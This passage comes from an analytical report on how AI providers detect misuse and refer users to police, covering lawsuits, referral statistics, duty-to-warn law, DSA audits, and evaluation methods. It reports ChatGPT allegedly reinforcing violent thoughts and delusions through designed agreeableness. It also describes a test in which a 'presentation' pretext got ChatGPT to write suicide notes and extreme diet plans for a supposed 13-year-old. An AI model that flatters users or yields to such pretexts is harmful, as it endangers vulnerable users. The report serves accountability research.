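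A design failure lies in how the product treats the user, whether or not a detector or reviewer is involved. The Gebala complaint alleges that GPT-4o "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts instead of challenging them. A company with this problem could have excellent investigators and still do harm, because they would see only the few flagged conversations.

Catching returning users requires better account matching. Preventing another decision like the one in June requires different referral criteria or different people applying them. Neither remedy would necessarily have helped Raine, because OpenAI handled self-harm differently. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reported that the company reserved police reports for threats to others and trained ChatGPT to steer suicidal users toward help. Most of the response to Raine therefore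 had to come from the model.

The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, focus on ChatGPT's design. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also argue that ChatGPT abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On this theory, ChatGPT is dangerous partly because of the agreeableness that makes it pleasant to use, which more monitoring would not remove.

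The states are using consumer protection law, so they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. This could be easier to prove than a wrongful-death claim, which requires a family to convince a court that particular replies contributed to the death. A state can compare what OpenAI told customers with what it knew about the product in general. The states want civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works.

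The states' argument has a gap, though, because agreeableness is a matter of degree, and warmth that endangers an isolated teenager may comfort somebody else. To show a defect, the states will need to identify a safer design that was available to OpenAI and show that it would still have served ordinary users. OpenAI responds that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are ahead of many rivals'. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the new version may be no less dangerous.

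OpenAI has since announced more design changes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes an October 30 post in which the company said that ChatGPT would give users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It would also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contained warning signs. Like the limits on Grok's image editor, these restrictions apply before anyone has to judge a user's intent, so historians and journalists will lose some legitimate help.

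### How the rule for telling the police changed

In June 2025, OpenAI looked for evidence of "credible and imminent planning". It later loosened the criteria because, as O'Leary explains, a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. The company restated the new approach in its April 2026 statement on violence.

Suppose a man writes for weeks about his hatred of former colleagues and begins asking about weapons, but never mentions a place or a date. Reviewers looking for a plan would find little of one. Under the newer criteria, they can still refer him based on the whole pattern, with help from mental health and behavioral experts in difficult cases.

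The April statement still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI changed the evidence that reviewers need but kept the wording of the threshold, so outsiders can't tell from the wording how many more people the company now reports.

The word "imminent" doesn't suit this case well. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who concluded in June that nothing was about to happen may have been literally correct. Some attackers take months to prepare, and reviewers who apply a rule requiring imminent violence will tend to clear them early on, when the police would have the most time to intervene.

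OpenAI has not explained when the change took effect or whether it reviewed any old cases. O'Leary wrote in February that the company had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the attack. If so, it could have reassessed the accounts it had recently banned for violence, and OpenAI says this account would have met the new criteria.

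### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company left out, including the countries involved, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests and any figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI also gave no number of users or conversations to compare with the number of referrals.

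ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 200 referrals is one for every four million users. That is rare, but it could still be too many or too few. Judging that would require knowing how many accounts reviewers considered but decided not to refer, and what the police found when they looked into the ones OpenAI sent.

OpenAI's 200 referrals to the police in three months show that the company now starts many of its contacts with them. By comparison, governments sent it 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, though the two counts cover different periods and kinds of case.

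OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One is about cyberstalking in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities allege that his chats over a two-month period included plans to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

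The referral may have saved a child's life, but it is weak evidence for the program as a whole. Rijo got the details from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, and the man's lawyer says he is innocent. Judging by the dates, he was also arrested around June 20, so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI counted.

The lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, nobody judging him could tell whether the chatbot had discouraged him or had introduced some of the ideas itself. Police should get both sides of the conversation, but a provider that reports a user may prefer to withhold the replies because they are evidence about its own product.

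OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to publishing bans, error rates or a country breakdown of referrals.

The most useful missing figure would be the number of accounts OpenAI banned for violence without telling the police. Each step of the Tumbler Ridge case is on record, so it shows how the process can fail, but not how often, because the public hears about such accounts mainly when their owners go on to kill. If OpenAI banned 1,000 people in 2025 on similar evidence, the newer criteria might have required 1,000 referrals to reach this one attacker. The decision not to call the police looks far worse if OpenAI banned only ten.

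Lawsuits are a similarly skewed sample. Families sue after a disaster, so the suits leave out cases where a chatbot talked someone out of an attack or a referral led to a quiet conversation at the front door. Bond reports that before the September complaints, people had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm to chatbot users.

### Notices to parents and trusted contacts

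For many people in distress, a relative is a better contact than a police officer. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's. If its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parents by email, text message or phone alert. It shares only the information parents need to support their child and does not let them read the conversations. In April 2026, the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive similar notices.

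These notices can have a much lower threshold than police reports, because a mistaken notice usually leads to an awkward talk at home. They could also reach some of the suicidal users whom OpenAI's police referrals do not cover.

But these notices depend on people signing up in advance. A teenager who wants privacy can open an account that no parent has linked, and some adults have no one they trust to name as a contact. Some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, and a notice could expose them to punishment. The person who receives the notice may also be the one in danger. In the Brazilian case the alleged target was the user's son, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were members of her family.

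OpenAI did not yet send parental notices when it banned her first account, and it describes them as a response to distress, not to threats against other people. But Corley's order says she "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". A company that knew this had reason to consider steps beyond closing the account.

### Whether providers should have a legal duty to warn

OpenAI's comparison with psychotherapists refers to the rule from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The plaintiffs want the courts to recognize that a chatbot company also owes a duty to people its users might hurt. OpenAI makes much the same argument against a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State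 University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned. That is harder to argue about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI staff had reviewed the account.

The comparison partly supports OpenAI. A therapist knows the patient, has clinical training and can ask another question before deciding, whereas a provider sees text from hundreds of millions of people, some of them writing fiction or joking. As OpenAI describes it, the therapist's duty also concerns a threat against a "readily identifiable person", but someone planning a mass attack may never name anyone.

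The provider is better placed in other respects, because it has an exact record of everything the user typed, sometimes over many months, and can now consult behavioral experts. OpenAI already reports some users, so the dispute is largely about who sets the standard and what happens when the company misjudges a case. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants mandatory reporting because "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from the product.

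Critics worry most about false alarms. Planned attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. A company that could be sued for failing to report, but not for reporting needlessly, would send the police nearly every flagged conversation. Officers would then have to find the few serious cases among many reports of fiction and angry jokes.

An unexpected visit from armed officers can endanger a person in crisis. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week, so sending the police to one in a hundred of them would mean 12,000 visits a week. These are strong reasons to exclude self-harm from any duty to call the police, but much weaker reasons to exclude threats to kill other people.

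People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, fears that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to those who need them, and sees the lawsuits as an attempt to regulate speech. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts could lose the only place they felt able to mention them, and with it any advice to get help. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. OpenAI's users already risk a referral under the company's voluntary practice, so a law requiring referrals should be judged by how many more people it would deter from confiding.

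If the duty depends on what a company knows, careful review exposes a provider to more liability, and it can avoid the duty by storing and reading nothing. The reporting law for child abuse images also covers only what a provider finds, which creates a similar incentive not to search, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still do. However, those images are much easier to recognize than a violent intention, so reporting them carries less risk of a mistake.

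A narrow duty would avoid most of these difficulties. It could apply only after a trained person had reviewed an account and found a credible threat of serious violence against others, and it could protect companies that followed a reasonable process but turned out to be wrong. It would not require anyone to scan more conversations. The number of reports would probably stay manageable, because human reviewers would reject most of the detectors' many false flags.

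A duty triggered by a company's own finding gives the company a reason not to make one. The central dispute in the Tumbler Ridge cases is whether OpenAI made such a finding. The plaintiffs say that investigators found a credible threat, while OpenAI says that it identified no credible and imminent planning. A workable law would have to make reviewers record their conclusions before any executive became involved, and let an outside authority inspect those records, including records of cases that were not referred.

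Even a prompt warning might not have prevented the attack. The RCMP would have received a report about a troubled teenager in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. Officers might have visited once and closed the file, or checked whether she could get a gun. The plaintiffs will have to persuade a court that a warning would probably have made a difference, and OpenAI's admission that it would make the referral today does not prove that.

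## Tests and audits by outsiders

Lawsuits give outsiders access to a provider's files only after something has gone badly wrong. To learn how enforcement works in ordinary cases, outsiders can test it with their own accounts, compare what providers disclose, or use European law to obtain internal records. A tester who files a complaint can see what the provider sends back but not whether anyone read the complaint. An auditor can check whether someone read it, but audits have so far been much better at examining procedures than at finding wrong decisions.

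### A test of ChatGPT's reporting form

OpenAI gives users in the EU a web form for reporting content. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of that form by CCDH, the campaigning group that later counted Grok's images. CCDH researchers opened a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old from Dublin. On September 16, 2025, they held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When it did not answer readily, they sometimes added that the material was for a presentation. ChatGPT's answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets.

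The next day, the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one at a time, then monitored the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, by email, after seven days, but did not say which report it was answering or promise any change to the model. CCDH reproduces the email but includes no comment from OpenAI on the test.

One reply to 20 reports is weak evidence of a 95% failure rate because all 20 came from one account on one day. If OpenAI's staff combine a user's reports into a single case, they would send only one reply, and the test would count as one observation. Even if OpenAI handled every report separately, one reply in 20 is compatible with a true reply rate of up to about 25%. Spreading the reports over many accounts, weeks and kinds of content would have given much stronger evidence.

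OpenAI could have read every report and used it to adjust the model without emailing a reply. Its silence may also have been legal, because the DSA requires services to tell people what they decided about a notice of illegal content, and an answer can be harmful without being illegal. CCDH's researchers also decided for themselves what counted as harmful, and ChatGPT had surrounded several of the answers with warnings. Those two facts matter for judging the model, but they hardly affect how to judge the reporting form, because even a mistaken complaint from a child about suicide deserves a prompt reply.

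The 2024 audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues included a comparison worth copying. X quickly removed the images they had reported as copyright violations, which showed that it was able to act. CCDH had no such comparison, so the lack of response to its reports could reflect an overloaded team, a faulty form or neglect of this kind of report.

Both tests examined what happens after somebody complains. To find out whether a provider would catch a scammer without a complaint, testers would need to run accounts that behave like a scammer's.

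### What the Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Two of the indicators are whether a company discloses the methods it uses to enforce its usage policy and whether it publishes statistics on enforcement. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers relied on public documents for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

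Two of the five indicators on usage policies cover enforcement. Two others cover who may use a company's model and for what, and every company passed both. The fifth covers differences between regions. A company's total for the five therefore limits what it could have scored on enforcement.

| Usage-policy score | Companies | Result on the two enforcement indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic | Passed both |
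| 80% | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | Passed at least one |
| 60% | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Passed one at most |
| 40% | Meta | Passed neither |

OpenAI might do better today, because the Index came out before the company's April 2026 statement on how it detects and reviews violence.

These scores measure what providers disclose, not how well they enforce their rules. A provider that banned the wrong person half the time could pass both indicators by describing its process and publishing its totals. xAI got the same usage-policy score as OpenAI in an index published in December 2025, the same month xAI gave all Grok users its image editor. Anyone who took that score as a safety rating would have been misled. xAI's zero scores on seven indicators about monitoring a model after release, in the same index, were a better warning.

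The scores also depend on the choice of indicators. Earlier editions included indicators for whether a company justified its enforcement decisions and allowed appeals. The 2025 edition replaced those with the ones about statistics and regional differences, so a provider could now get full marks for its usage policy even if it hears no appeals.

Wan and colleagues report that the average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and they conclude that transparency has declined. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. But 55 of the indicators were new and nine were unchanged, so part of the fall is probably due to harder questions.

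No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Without them, outsiders can't turn a count of bans into a rate.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The DSA can force a company to open its records, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the six months to September 2025, according to Lorente and Gardhouse's *Between search and platform* (2026), and 159.1 million in the following half-year, according to Search Engine Journal. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, which brought the number of services under these rules to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

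From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks including the spread of illegal content and effects on minors, mental well-being, elections and public security, according to the European Commission. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI will also have to undergo an independent audit every year, give vetted researchers access to internal data and report on its content moderation twice a year. The company chooses its own auditor. Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

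It is less clear which conversations these duties cover. In an example Stan takes from Politico, the law should apply when a user asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If that is right, the law's coverage is uncertain for the other 54%. These probably include most of the misuse described so far, because drafting a love letter or a fake call from a bank doesn't require a web search.

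Vermeulen and Lemoine compare the decision with the one on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. But they argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should include the underlying model even if the law doesn't cover the chat function, because the model's design also shapes the search answers.

Lorente and Gardhouse went further in an article published before the designation. They argued that ChatGPT does a search engine's job even without searching the web, because it answers questions using what it learned from the internet during training. They also thought its customized GPTs gave it features of a platform. Their argument works well for someone who wants a fact, but less well for someone who spends an evening telling ChatGPT how much they hate their classmates, because that person isn't looking for information.

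Where people encounter a chatbot also affects its legal status, so two very similar chatbots can have different duties. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

Data access could be the most useful change for outside researchers. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks and judge whether a company's measures against them are adequate. They might ask, for example, how often OpenAI's self-harm detectors miss a user in danger, though OpenAI could reply that private chats fall outside the designation. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This is valuable on a social network, where strangers can see one another's posts, but less useful for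 ChatGPT, which normally shows people only their own conversations.

OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description of ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", but this does not settle how the rules apply to chat. The new duties have not yet begun, so any evidence about how well they work has to come from services the Commission designated earlier.

### What audits of social media catch and miss

The auditing firm KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 audits of large platforms and search engines. Nineteen ended with a negative overall opinion. Yet the auditors rated 79% of individual obligations positive, 15% positive with comments, and 6% negative.

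The overall verdicts are hard to compare because auditors treated open Commission investigations differently. X received no negative opinion on any obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram also faced many investigations, and their auditors therefore gave no overall opinion.

Of the obligations audited, companies did worst at telling people promptly what they had decided about a report and how to challenge the decision, with 43% of audits negative. CCDH tested something similar at OpenAI, but an auditor with the company's records can establish whether missing replies are typical, which a test from a single account can't. Negative opinions also became more common on complaint handling and on measures against people who repeatedly misuse a service.

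Audits reveal much less about whether a company punished the right people. The DSA requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. KPMG reports that all the platforms did, but this conclusion is based mostly on processes and controls covered by other parts of the law. An auditor can confirm, without rereading the cases, that a company has a review procedure and follows it, but the company could follow that procedure perfectly and still ban the bank's trainer. Some auditors examined results directly, but auditors did not consistently explain in the reports which approach they had used.

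Because of ongoing investigations, auditors could not reach a conclusion on the risk assessments of several social media companies. None of the 23 audits was negative on access for researchers, though KPMG cautions that the auditors did limited testing. In late 2025, X refused the data request from Fontana's team.

Outsiders can also check whether a platform's figures are consistent. The DSA requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database and to publish regular summaries. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million of these records from the second half of 2025 with the summaries for eight social networks.

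All eight platforms had problems, even though the summaries followed a new standard template. X sent almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days, and its median delay between making a decision and recording it was 30.9 days. TikTok's median was 17.6 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually recorded decisions on the same day. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Some platforms also submitted information to the database that conflicted with their summaries.

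This kind of comparison finds late, missing and impossible numbers without anyone reading private messages. It can't find wrong decisions, such as the suspension of an innocent person, because the records don't identify the user or the content. The filing duty applies only to online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine may leave OpenAI's bans out of the database.

ChatGPT's first audit report may not be out by early 2028. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit report about a year and a half after their designations, and OpenAI could take as long.

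### What an adequate evaluation would measure

A better evaluation would look for mistakes that nobody has complained about and follow cases through to their consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic publish only fragments of the information it would need.

| Measure | What it would show | What OpenAI and Anthropic publish |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of unflagged traffic | How much misuse the detectors miss | No rate for live traffic; Anthropic has compared Clio's ratings with its classifiers' flags |
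| Planted test cases | Whether detection, review and action work together | Tests of models and classifiers, but not of the whole process |
| Blind second review | How often reviewers ban or clear the wrong people | Anthropic gives appeals and overturned bans; OpenAI describes internal checks without results |
| Time to action | How long offenders stay active | OpenAI gives median times, for the EU only |
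| Return of banned users | Whether bans last | Individual cases |
| Harm prevented | Whether enforcement protects anyone | Individual cases and OpenAI's count of police referrals |

Random sampling is a poor way to find missed misuse when misuse is rare. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million accounts, the detector missed 500 misusers, or about one in every 200,000 unflagged accounts. An evaluator who checked 10,000 of those accounts at random would probably find none. That result would still be statistically compatible with almost 30,000 missed misusers, in which case the detector would be catching only about a quarter of all misusers instead of 95%.

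The evaluator could find many more of the missed misusers by sampling mainly from accounts that scored just below the detector's threshold. Suppose 400 of the 500 missed misusers were among the million unflagged accounts with the highest scores. A random sample of 25,000 from that group would contain about ten of them. The evaluator would still need a smaller sample from the remaining accounts, and would probably miss misusers to whom the detector gives very low scores.

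Planted cases help with those offenders because the testers know which accounts are breaking the rules. Testers could open 100 accounts and use each one to imitate the bank impersonator, spreading requests over several days. If the provider banned 80, its true success rate against that behavior would probably be between about 72% and 88%. The testers should also plant innocent accounts, such as a fraud trainer's, to count wrongful bans.

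Accounts invented for such tests may look artificial and, like laboratory test sets, cover only known schemes. Testers also have to break the usage policy, so they need permission or a promise that the provider will not take legal action. The Transparency Index has an indicator for whether a company discloses its policy on such protection. Fontana's team had none when it collected Grok's replies.

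A second review of randomly chosen bans, as suggested earlier for Anthropic, works best if the new reviewers don't know the original decision, because people who know that a colleague banned an account may be inclined to agree. The sample should also include flagged accounts that reviewers cleared and, for violence, accounts that the provider banned but did not report to the police. Such a sample in the summer of 2025 might have included the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account and given someone else a chance to reconsider the decision not to report it.

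The time a provider takes to act on a violation depends on when measurement begins. If a provider bans a scammer 20 minutes after the first flag, but the scam began six weeks earlier, measuring from the flag will make enforcement look very fast. Measuring from the first message that broke a rule, and reporting the slowest tenth of cases along with the median, would be more informative.

A provider's count of banned users who return can also be misleading. It includes only the people the provider recognizes, so poor account matching may make the figure look better. Testers whose accounts the provider had banned could avoid this problem by opening new ones from the same phone or with the same payment card, and recording how many were still open a month later.

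Prevented harm is the hardest thing to measure because nobody sees what would have happened without the ban. For minor violations, a provider could choose at random between a warning and a short suspension, then compare how often people broke the rules again. Experimenting like this on people who seem to be planning an attack would be indefensible. For scams, banks and messaging services could check whether payments to a group's accounts fell after a ban. A drop in the group's use of ChatGPT would be weak evidence that the ban prevented harm, because the group may have moved to another model.

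### Privacy and help to evaders

Providers have a good privacy argument against letting outsiders read people's chats, but it applies to only some of these measures. Planted cases contain no real conversations. A second review of bans mostly uses chats that the provider's staff have already opened, and an outside reviewer could read them on the provider's systems, with every access logged. If a business customer has zero data retention, there may be no text to review.

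Sampling unflagged chats is more intrusive because it exposes people whom nobody suspected. Software could summarize the chats first, so that a person reads only those that look concerning. That would reduce the intrusion, but summaries can still leak private details, as the attack on a copy of Clio showed. Asking for volunteers would solve the problem of consent, but the sample would include few scammers. Still, OpenAI was already hiring hundreds of contractors to read ordinary chats and rate ChatGPT's answers. If that is acceptable for improving a product, reading a much smaller sample to measure how much abuse the company misses seems acceptable too.

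The other objection is that detailed results would help people evade detection. If OpenAI announced that it caught 90% of romance scams but only 40% of fake bank calls, some criminals would switch to fake bank calls. A provider could avoid this by publishing broad figures after a delay and giving the details only to an auditor or regulator. It could safely publish the share of bans that were wrong immediately, since that figure wouldn't help offenders avoid a ban.

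Wan and colleagues make a similar argument about the measures companies take against model theft, which they believe companies can describe in general terms with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies did so, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The comparison has limits, because describing a security measure is less risky than disclosing how often it fails. It supports publishing general error rates, but not a list of the weakest detectors.

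Providers can also manipulate any published measure. A company that wants a low overturn rate can reject more appeals, and one that knows when planted tests will arrive can put its best reviewers on duty that week. Someone outside the company therefore has to choose the sample and the timing. An auditor chosen by the company may be reluctant to insist on this, so it would be safer for a regulator to draw the sample.
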